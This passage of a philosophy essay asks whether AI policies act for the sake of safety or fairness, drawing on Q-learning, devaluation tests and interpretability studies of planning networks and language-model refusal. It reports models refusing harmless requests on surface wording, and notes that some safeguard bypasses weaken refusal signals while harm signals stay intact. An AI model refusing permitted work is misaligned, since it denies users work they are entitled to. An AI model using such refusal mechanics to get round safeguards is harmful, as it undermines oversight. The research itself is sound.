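or 12.6%, so a policy that brings the two risks together slows down. Engineers could add a trigger for this pair, but 12 hazards form 66 pairs, and then there are triples. Here the list goes wrong because no part of it concerns what the hazards have in common.

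The danger state can also be crude. If it only adds up signals from detectors, it will still rise at a wet floor after engineers fit wheels that grip perfectly. It is then wrong about danger, and one correction to it changes all five responses, whereas the list would need five corrections. But a state that responded fully to danger would also have to depend on whether anyone was likely to get hurt, not only on the usual signs of danger.

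A person can care about safety without responding to every danger. Many people live above ground that gives off radon, an odourless radioactive gas, and do nothing about it, but most of them would open a window or call a builder once they learned that radon causes cancer. New evidence can engage their concern for safety even if nobody prepared that connection in advance, which can't happen in a policy with a fixed list of dangers. This suggests a workable test: a policy acts for safety, and not just for the items on a list, to the extent that new kinds of danger can affect its behaviour through the same state that familiar kinds affect.

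The agent doesn't need a word or a definition for whatever unites the cases. *Who is a Reasoner?* discusses an example by Susanna Siegel in which you usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza but stop after one and decide that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, you are responding to its saltiness, its greasy look, a person you dislike who loves pepperoni, and an argument against eating meat. You haven't classified the pizza as too salty or too greasy, but your aversion would weaken if the next bite were less salty or the grease turned out to be glare from the lights. Very different facts bear on one verdict, though you couldn't say what they are. The example also shows that unity is not enough, since your dislike of the other person is no reason to think badly of the pizza. The relevant consideration has to be what unites the cases. According to *From duty for the right reasons*, Arpaly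 and Timothy Schroeder require in their later work that an agent's concern for the right or the good be "correctly conceptualized".

By this test, Robot B slows because a person is ahead, and it has no state that other dangers could affect. Robot C does better because it forecasts collisions with people, trolleys and forklifts, probably including some it never encountered in training. But it would carry a smoking battery past a row of workers without slowing, because it forecasts no collision. It is therefore accurate to say that C slows to avoid collisions, but C slows for the sake of safety only insofar as the danger in question is a collision.

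### Fairness and the lender

Fairness varies even more than safety does, and people disagree about what it is. Suppose engineers give a new lender each applicant's ethnic group and a running count of approvals, and train it to keep the difference in approval rates between two ethnic groups below 2 percentage points. The lender also lowers the chance of approval by 30 percentage points for anyone who has taken a long break from work. If 50% of women and 10% of men have taken one, approval rates for men and women differ by 30 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 12 points. The lender doesn't correct this gap because its training didn't address it. It responds to one of the facts that can make lending unfair, just as a robot with a single hazard on its list responds to one danger.

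A loan officer who cared about fairness would treat the 12-point gap as the same kind of problem once she heard of it. Before deciding whether to close it, she would probably want to know whether people who have taken a break repay less often, and whether that would justify refusing them. A state that grouped unfair cases together would therefore have to respond to both the size of a difference and the possible justifications for it, which requires much more information than a count of approvals provides.

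The original lender is even further from acting on the unfairness of the gap between the groups, since it represents neither the groups nor the gap. Its case therefore doesn't depend on whether it would also have to represent the gap as unfair, or the unfairness as a reason.

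## Learned action values, predicted outcomes and planning

A robot might slow down near people because it predicts a collision, or because doing so has scored well in the past. Researchers call a system *model-based* if it predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and uses those predictions to choose among them. They call it *model-free* if it relies on stored estimates of how good its actions are. This difference matters to whether a system acts for a reason, because a model-free robot may have no internal state that represents the collision it avoids.

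### Q-learning

The best-known model-free method is *Q-learning*. For each situation s and action a, the system stores a number Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the rule for revising this number after each action:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,\big]$$

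Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation the action led to, and the max term is the highest stored value among the actions available there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The square brackets contain the gap between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one, and the learning rate α determines how much of that gap the update closes. The system mostly takes the action with the highest stored value, but occasionally picks one at random so that it keeps learning about the others.

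Policy-gradient methods are model-free too, but they adjust how likely each action is and need not store how good it is.

### The devaluation test

Suppose a system has learned that pressing a lever yields food worth 10, and the food then becomes worthless. The stored value stays at 10 until the system presses the lever again and receives a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, that press changes the value to 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9. Each further press removes a tenth of what is left, so after ten presses the value is 10 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5. If the system could earn 1 by doing something else, it would press the lever 22 times before switching.

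A model-based system represents the fact that the lever yields food separately from the food's value. When its estimate of that value drops to zero, the system stops pressing the lever immediately.

Model-free learning is even slower when the reward comes at the end of a sequence. If the system has to press the lever and then open a flap to reach the food, the update for pressing the lever uses the stored value of opening the flap, which is also out of date.

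| Rounds since the food became worthless | Stored value of opening the flap | Stored value of pressing the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 7.4 |

Psychologists devised this test for animals. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without having to press. The researchers then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. Later the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered no food. Rats that had come to refuse the lever's pellets pressed less than rats that had come to refuse the other kind.

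Withholding the food was essential because it kept the rats from learning during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. A Q-learner would have pressed equally often in both groups, since its stored values for the lever would have started out equal and fallen at the same rate. The rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

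Adams found in 1982 that this depends on how much practice the rats have had. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less once the food had lost its value. After 500, they pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Psychologists call the flexible behaviour *goal-directed* and the inflexible behaviour *habitual*. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning compares goal-directed behaviour to model-based choice and habitual behaviour to model-free choice. A well-practised rat and a less practised one may press the lever in the same way until the food loses its value.

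Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991 that rats that had fallen ill once after earning a new food pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again before the test. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* groups this effect, called incentive learning or retasting, with devaluation. The rats presumably still expected the food when they pressed, but that expectation put them off only after they had experienced the food as unpleasant.

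Robot C is like the rats that had not yet retasted the food. It responds immediately if its speed no longer leads to a collision, as when people stand behind a barrier. But if engineers wrapped it in thick foam so that running into someone did no harm, C would still forecast a collision and slow down, because it follows a fixed rule against collisions and has no separate estimate of how bad they are.

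### What a stored value stands for

Robot B could have learned by Q-learning. When its person detector fires, slowing down has a stored value of −1. Keeping full speed has a stored value of about −8.3, because a person is there 83% of the time, as with Robot A's tape. One could say that the −8.3 represents the danger to the person, represents only that going fast is bad, or represents nothing.

A learned action value is a poor candidate for representing danger. An 83% chance of losing 10 points and a certain loss of 8.3 points for a scratched wheel would produce the same value. If people started wearing protective clothing, there would be no way to tell from the value which part of it to revise. As Aronowitz points out, a reward is a single number tied to a moment, with very little structure, and a stored value therefore has very little structure too.

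But the value is attached to the combination of full speed and a state that represents a person ahead, and together they come close to meaning "going fast with a person ahead is bad". The detector supplies the bottom level of content, the fact that a person is ahead. The value supplies something like the top level, that this fact is a reason against going fast. Nothing represents the middle level, that going fast is dangerous, so a system can apparently have the bottom and top levels without the middle one.

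It is less clear whether the value represents badness. It can be wrong about future reward. The lever's value of 10 was wrong once the food became worthless, and this error explains the useless presses. Rusanen and colleagues accordingly count expected rewards among the representations in reinforcement learning. Yet a forecast of reward is not automatically a judgement that something is good. For the agent that ran past the coin, the value estimate was high at the end wall, but the policy ran straight through it. Butlin's slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, on whether AI systems could have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, start from the idea that such experiences represent things as good or bad, "to-be-obtained or to-be-avoided". A Q-value arguably does this because the system uses it to choose, but that is not evidence that the system has experiences.

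For policies trained by policy gradients, the third answer is more plausible. Under the rule for a single weight, the log-odds of slowing down keep rising as long as slowing down scores better, whether by 7 points or a tenth of a point. So the log-odds don't settle at an estimate of how good slowing down is. They make the robot slow down, but there is no obvious fact they could misrepresent. The robot's detector may still represent a person, in which case the robot can slow down because a person is there without having any state that represents slowing down as good.

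### Forward search and action for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, assumes that there are several forms of agency and argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form. Some of these learners use a model of their environment for *forward search*, which means working out what different actions would lead to before acting. He thinks we may reasonably say that these learners can also act for reasons.

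To see what search adds, give a robot three options when someone steps into the aisle. It forecasts a 60% chance of a collision if it keeps its speed, 2% if it slows down and 5% if it steers wide. A collision costs 10, slowing costs 1 and steering costs 0.3. The expected losses are

$$0.6 \times 10 = 6, \qquad 0.02 \times 10 + 1 = 1.2, \qquad 0.05 \times 10 + 0.3 = 0.8$$

so the robot steers wide. If it then detects a wet floor and raises the chance of a collision while steering to 30%, the expected loss from steering becomes 3.3 and it slows down instead. It need never have met a person on a wet floor before.

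This calculation includes a separate state for the possible collision, and that state affects which option the robot chooses. The robot therefore meets the representation argument's requirements for collisions. In a Q-learner, the fact that speed leads to collisions affected the stored values during training, but the robot doesn't use that fact when it chooses. Butlin's earlier condition, that a system must learn from how its outputs affect later inputs, doesn't distinguish these two robots, since both can meet it.

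Others draw the boundary elsewhere. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency, so a pure Q-learner would not be an agent. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to describe agents by how far they have each of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva looking for a place to settle is a modest kind of agent. A Q-learner has expectations in their sense, because it assigns expected values to its actions, and it learns when rewards differ from those values, but it does not plan. Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent", and proponents of all three views can agree about what a Q-learner lacks.

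It is harder to say whether acting for a reason always requires prediction. Pete, who locks his front door without thinking, seems to act for a reason without predicting anything. His move to a flat where the door locks itself was in effect a devaluation test. If he soon stops turning the key, the risk of burglary was still guiding his habit, even if he never pictured a burglar. If he carries on for years, he resembles the rats trained for 500 presses. Huckleberry Finn can also protect Jim for the reason that Jim is a person, without predicting anything. Some reasons are about what will happen and others are about how things already are, and only the first kind obviously requires prediction. Butlin's claim that forward search makes a system capable of acting for reasons is therefore easier to accept than the claim that nothing else could.

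Search also doesn't guarantee that a system represents the right outcome. The game-playing program MuZero plans with a model trained to predict rewards, good moves and the value of positions. A robot with such a model might predict only the points its actions would earn. Devaluation can help reveal whether it also represents harm, if testers change harm and points separately. Suppose engineers stop deducting points for collisions that still hurt people. If the robot then stops avoiding people, it was avoiding them to save points. If it takes less care around people when it has foam padding, even though the deductions continue, it was at least partly trying to prevent harm to them.

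### Railton on evaluation

The philosopher Peter Railton has a more ambitious account, in which evaluation matters as much as prediction. Hochstetter and Wong (2017), in *Comment*, list four problems that Railton thinks any theory of acting for a reason must solve:

1. Reasons can cause the right movement in the wrong way, as when the climber's grip loosens.
2. Guiding one's activity by a reason looks like another thing that one does for a reason, which starts a regress.
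3. People respond to reasons without deliberating, as the footballer does.
4. People make up reasons afterwards, as the shoppers did, and something has to distinguish these from the real ones.

Railton's answer to all four is the affective system, the brain areas that process emotion and reward. He thinks this system continually models and evaluates situations, actions and outcomes, and that its evaluations direct what we do. This would stop the regress if an evaluation can change behaviour without the person first deciding to be guided by it. It would also explain how someone can respond to a reason without deliberating, because the system keeps evaluating even when they don't stop to think.

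Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, describes such modelling in rats. When a rat that has explored a maze approaches an important fork, activity in its mental map briefly spreads down the paths ahead. If the rat chooses one path and doesn't hear the expected click of the food tray, the activity can spread back and down the other path, and the rat turns round. While the rat rests, the activity also includes short cuts it has never taken. The forward activity occurs before the rat is overtrained, which fits Adams's finding that long practice makes behaviour less sensitive to its outcome.

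Butlin and Railton both connect acting for reasons with internal models, but they would judge Robot C differently. C does a simple forward search when it checks whether a lower speed would prevent the collision. However, Railton's account seems to require that C evaluate the collision, which it doesn't do.

Hochstetter and Wong object that Railton's four problems presuppose that mental states cause actions. Philosophers who follow Anscombe would probably reject all four. Hochstetter and Wong also doubt that one system could solve them, because the parts of the brain that plan and carry out movements must be involved too. Emotions also do more than evaluate. When a frightened animal freezes, its muscles stiffen, its heart slows and its attention sharpens. Some of these effects help the animal choose what to do next, but others act on the body more directly. An emotional state can therefore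 influence behaviour without supplying a reason for it, so citing the affective system is not enough to explain guidance.

Railton sometimes sets a lower standard for machines. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton 2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as, roughly, a robust capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately. Robot B does something like this for one feature, the presence of a person. Chai and Railton set a higher standard for safety. They think feedback will make AI agents safer only if the agents can recognise and evaluate harms and benefits to others, and have a reward function that gives these weight. In support, they cite the principle that an effective regulator needs a model of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby's theorem is too weak to establish this, since even a robot that always slows down qualifies as a model under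 the theorem. A better argument is that a robot with no way to recognise harm can't respond to a new kind of harm until it has been penalised for it.

### How an agent divides up situations

Aronowitz locates values in a system's *state space*, the division of the world into situations and of the system's behaviour into options. A system needs this division before it can store values or make predictions. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in separating meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "Should I have meat or dairy?" She might have eaten something else if she had asked whether she wanted spicy food. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values aspects of her former religious life, and that these values survive in how she divides up her options.

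Suppose the warehouse robot is a Q-learner with a single state for "obstacle ahead", which covers both people and empty trolleys. It loses 10 points for passing a person at full speed and none for passing a trolley. If a quarter of the obstacles are people, full speed loses 2.5 points on average, which is more than slowing down loses, so the robot slows down for every obstacle. If only one obstacle in twenty is a person, full speed loses 0.5 points on average, which is less than slowing down loses, so the robot speeds past everyone. The penalty for endangering people is the same in both cases, but the robot can't treat people differently from trolleys because its state space doesn't separate them.

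Distinguishing people from trolleys is therefore sometimes necessary for caring about people, but it is hardly sufficient. A burglar distinguishes occupied houses from empty ones, but not out of concern for the residents. Masha's question might also be a leftover habit. It would be easier to credit her with the old values if she resisted giving up the question after noticing that it spoiled her lunches. Aronowitz restricts her claim to agents who, like us, have limited computing power. An ideal agent could consider every distinction, so we could infer less from the ones it chose to draw.

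In machines, designers may decide how situations are divided into states. The bank left ethnic group out of the lender's inputs, so the lender puts applicants with the same income, debts and postcode in the same state, whatever their group. One conception of fairness requires this, but the same state space prevents the lender from tracking another, equal approval rates across groups.

### A network that learned to plan

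Training a policy by a model-free method does not settle whether it plans or has only stored tendencies. Researchers have looked inside networks trained this way and found one that plans. The theorems about capable agents had already given some grounds for doubting that such policies have only stored tendencies, because they suggest that a policy of this kind may carry information about its environment. The difference matters if acting for reasons requires forward search, since a policy with only stored tendencies would then not act for reasons.

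*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers trained the network for 250 million moves on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes, without giving it a model of the game. The network has a memory and passes information through its three layers three times before each move.

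Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the evaluations influence what it does. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better when given the network's internal activity than when given the board itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a route when a problem arose. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, the plans improved during those steps.

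To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. They steered the network towards the longer path by changing its activity at a few squares, marking squares on the short route as "never". When made in the last layer, these changes led the player to solve the level by the long path in 98.8% of cases and to push the box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, though with wide variation. In some examples, the network's plans also adapted when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a level.

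The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans came mostly from watching them change. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) went further by erasing parts of the memory of a similar network, trained on 10 × 10 boards. This memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square mostly means that the player or a box will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these 59 channels stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

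The network builds its plans with weights that extend a route one square at a time in the direction of the push. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned model of the game because they match how a push changes a box's position. When a route hits a wall, negative numbers appear there and spread back along the route, erasing it and letting an alternative develop. In one level, the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. In a larger test, the same kind of intervention preserved the failing plan in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves and in 49% for those that store imminent ones. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

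By Butlin's standard, this network is a good candidate for acting for reasons, even though its training was model-free. It represents where boxes would go, and those representations help determine its moves. If a wall blocks a route, the wall seems to be the network's reason for going another way.

Sokoban gives a penalty of 0.1 points for every step, which favours short routes, and the network usually takes them. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of a plan doesn't depend on its length. Since routes grow at a steady rate, a short one normally connects box and target first and then suppresses its rivals. To separate a route's length from how soon it is completed, they started the network with a route of 13 squares and one of 7, each drawn to within two squares of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it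 chose the shorter one.

So the network relies on a proxy for shortness, which lies in the timing of its own planning. This proxy is harder to find than yellow tape, because changing an ordinary level would probably not reveal it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that a separate part of the network, which estimates future reward, does count the squares in the plan. If so, the network carries information about length but doesn't use it to choose a route. A system can evidently plan for the sake of one consideration while merely acting in line with another. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference from the training reward benign, but they also see the network as an example of a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues goals of its own by internal reasoning.

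Both studies concern one unusual network design in a game with simple rules. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a different kind of network playing Sokoban, and from another game, but leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

### A network with an editable goal

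One maze-solving network represents where a goal is, but there is no evidence that it plans. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

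Distances in the maze partly predict whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the two, always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4%. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the length of the route. This is odd for a planner, since walls can make the route to nearby cheese long. The network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

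About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese. The researchers could often send the network to a spot without cheese by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activation values to a high number. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of their edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. It was hard to steer the network to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

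These channels pass the usual tests for representing the cheese's location. They carry the information, the network uses it, and the researchers could make it wrong. Since the edited network heads for the place where the altered channels indicate the cheese is, it is natural to say that the cheese's location guides it. The network is also attracted to the corner, because the cheese used to be there during training.

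The experiments don't identify a state that represents the cheese as good. Mini and colleagues also computed how the network's activity in a maze changes when cheese is added, and subtracted that difference. The network then became much less likely to go for the cheese, but they found that the subtraction often has the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. After devaluation, a rat no longer wants its pellets but still knows where they are, whereas this edit seems to remove the information about where the cheese is. A test of whether the network values the cheese would have to leave that information in place and change only what the network does with it.

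## Safety and fairness inside language models

The edits to the maze network could not separate information about the cheese from what the network does with it. In language models, researchers have come closer to separating information about harm from the behaviour of refusing a request. Developers train these models to refuse requests that could get someone hurt. A refusal could plausibly be an act done for the sake of safety, but the model might also refuse only because the request resembles others it was trained to refuse, whether or not anything in the model represents harm.

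### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the internal activity of three open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and has a pattern of activity for each one. A few fixed tokens after the user's request mark where the reply begins. The researchers compared the activity at the last token of the request with that at the last of these markers.

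The most informative requests were those the models handled wrongly, by accepting harmful ones or refusing harmless ones. At the end of the request, harmful requests produced similar activity whether the model went on to accept or refuse them, and so did harmless requests. At the last marker, activity was instead similar among requests the model was about to refuse, and among those it was about to accept. The activity therefore seems to carry information mainly about harmfulness at first, and mainly about refusal a few tokens later.

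The researchers turned each contrast into a direction for steering by subtracting one average pattern of activity from another:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{accepted}}$$

The averages for harm are taken at the end of the request, and those for refusal at the last marker. Adding the harmfulness direction to Llama 3's activity for harmless requests made it refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The two directions have little in common. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged about 0.1 in Llama 2.

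Both directions can produce refusals, so refusals alone can't show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a word used to refuse. A direction that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should therefore leave that answer unchanged, while one that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change it to "Certainly".

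| Change to the model's activity | Reply to a harmless request | Answer when asked if the request could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usually complies | "No" |
| Push towards harmfulness | Often refuses | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Push towards refusal | Refuses | Mostly stays "No" |

With harmful requests, a push away from harmfulness changed the answer to "No", and a push away from refusal did not.

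The refusal direction resembles the wheel command of the robot with the giant table, because it drives an output and it is hard to say what would make it false. The harmfulness direction is more than a command, since the same push leads to a refusal in one setting and to "Certainly" in another. The model uses the information differently depending on the question, which is one of Dung's requirements for a belief. The information can also be wrong, as it was when the researchers pushed a harmless request towards harmfulness.

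### Whether a refusal depends on harm

Llama 3 refused to answer the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" For harmless requests like this one, the model's activity at the end of the request marked it as harmless. Zhao and colleagues take this to support an earlier suggestion that superficial features of a request can trigger a refusal. If so, "strangle" works like the yellow tape in the warehouse: it accompanied harm in training and now triggers the response even without harm. The opposite also happens, when a model's activity marks a request as harmful but the model complies. Similarly, some methods of getting round safeguards weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

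Refusing a request and representing it as harmful can therefore each occur without the other. Even when a model refuses a harmful request and its harmfulness signal is strong, the wording may have caused the refusal, just as Kant's shopkeeper may charge a fair price because it is good for business. Strengthening the harmfulness signal on harmless requests shows that it can cause refusals, but not how often it does.

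*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines what refusal depends on in four models and finds that it varies. In OLMo, interventions indicate that refusal depends on harm. The evidence for GPT-OSS, which reasons in writing before it answers, suggests the same but is only correlational. In a third model, refusal depends on moral content more broadly, and in the fourth it could depend on either. Saying that a model refused because the request was harmful may therefore be true of one model and false of another that refuses the same requests.

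The separation has held up fairly well. In GPT-OSS the two directions had a similarity of 0.16, and *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) applies the distinction to languages with less training text, and attributes safety failures there to the step from representing harm to acting on it. The steering results are less reliable. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steering towards harm changed 33% of Qwen2.5's judgements. It also changed 23% of Llama 3.1's at first, but none when the researchers repeated the Llama test and included a random direction of the same size for comparison.

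It is also unclear how unified these representations of harm are. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of harmful request. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other kinds, while the refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. The harmfulness directions are therefore neither fully separate nor a single representation of danger. A new kind of harm could affect refusal through whatever the directions share, but these similarities don't measure how well it would. Zhao and colleagues present their findings as an existence proof in fairly small models, and allow that other models may organize these representations differently.

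### Moral content, judgement or the word "morally"

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that handle moral judgement in general, not only harm. They typically give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and find which parts make "justified" or "wrong" the more likely next word. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that such a sentence is about a moral matter, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A part that changes the answer could be responding to any of these.

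To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words, with one version better than the other. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve non-moral norms, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) or etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party). Descriptive pairs, such as a good and a bad harvest, involve no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 whose ratings matched what they had intended. They showed each pair, with and without "morally", to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

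The study concentrates on *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers ran the worse version of a pair but copied one head's output from the better version, and recorded how far the answer moved. A simple comparison would be misleading here. In an earlier search on one small Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral sentences than on neutral ones, but only because nearly every head did more on those sentences. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect e on a pair i by the total for all heads:

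$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

If a head moves the answer by 0.02 and the effects of all heads add up to 0.4, its share is 5%.

They then used the new pairs to test the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral in the earlier search. With "morally" in the sentence, the heads' share was the same on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other normative pairs. Without "morally", the heads' share was as large when someone wins or loses a raffle, where there is no conduct to judge, as when someone breaks a norm. The heads seem to belong to a general system for telling good from bad.

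The researchers also examined *features*. These are patterns that a separate program learns so that it can describe a network's activity using only a few of them at a time, out of a long list. The features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". They were almost as active for a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" as for a moral phrase, and nearly inactive when the word was missing.

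Yet the models carry information about which norm is involved. When they completed the phrase "is a matter of", the most probable of five standards agreed with the human raters 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also removed or swapped the direction associated with moral words in eight of the smaller models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and the preference on other pairs by less or not at all.

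The study undermines the inference that a component represents morality because it changes moral answers. The models' moral answers may still respond to moral considerations. Huckleberry Finn can respond to Jim's being a person without classifying that as a moral matter. Similarly, a model could judge that mocking a child is bad because of what it does to the child, while using the same heads it uses to judge that forgetting a tent is bad.

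A further test varied who was at risk. One phrase described driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and its twin described leaving your own unfastened. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and wording, the models preferred the safer version more strongly when others were at risk, and they did not prefer it less strongly in any combination. A classifier trained on the main pairs also correctly classified which twin was the moral one from the models' activity 90% of the time. But the heads, features and neurons the researchers had found accounted for little of the difference in the answers.

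The models in this study mostly answered by completing a sentence with a single word. When they instead had to choose between options labelled A and B, only about half of the models were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any comparison set of random heads. Judging an act and choosing one may therefore not always depend on the same parts of a model.

### What steering shows about moral features

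Liga and colleagues also computed a steering direction from the non-moral pairs, which concerned prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. Adding it to a model's activity raised evaluations of moral, non-moral and merely descriptive phrases in all 14 models. A direction's effect on moral answers is therefore not enough to show that it represents morality, though researchers who had derived a direction from moral examples alone might have concluded that it did.

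A better control compares one kind of moral matter with others. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, using *moral foundations theory*, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used scenarios to find a direction for each foundation in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and checked the directions on Reddit posts labelled by people. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, pushing the model along the foundation's direction shifted its questionnaire answers towards that foundation, roughly in proportion to the size of the push.

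This is good evidence that the fairness direction influences what a model says about fairness, but it doesn't show that the direction influences how the model treats people. A banker can give sincere answers about fairness in a survey and never think of it when approving loans. Pushing along these directions also shifted answers about political ideology, so the directions may represent something broader than their labels.

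Failing to find a moral component is also weak evidence that a model lacks one. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a model 54 moral prompts and used a tool that lists highly active neurons and describes what each responds to. Only about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In versions of the trolley problem, where one can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, the first such neuron was typically third on the list, compared with ninth for the other prompts.

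Dasdan and colleagues warn against reading much into either figure. Moral reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which is about ethics by itself, and a very active neuron may not affect the verdict. In the trolley problem, neurons that respond to people, numbers and tracks could together encode everything the verdict depends on.

Premise 2 of the representation argument can hold even when the computation is spread out, because a pattern over many numbers can represent something as well as a single neuron can. The directions for harmfulness and fairness are already patterns over thousands of numbers. The premise would be in doubt if a model responded sensitively to fairness but no pattern, however spread out, carried information about it. A very scattered representation mainly makes the premise hard to test, because researchers have to find a pattern before they can change it.

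### What training by reward adds

Many of these models learned about morality before they received any reward. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied three models trained only to predict text. Probes could detect six moral foundations, including fairness. The directions they found were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. That information would help a model predict text, since people write differently about cheating and cruelty.

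Yu and colleagues compared seven such models with versions further trained to follow instructions. All seven already distinguished the five foundations before this training, which strengthened the distinction in some models and weakened it in others. Steering moved the smaller Llama 3.1 model's answers about three times as much after the training as before, but it moved the Qwen models' answers less.

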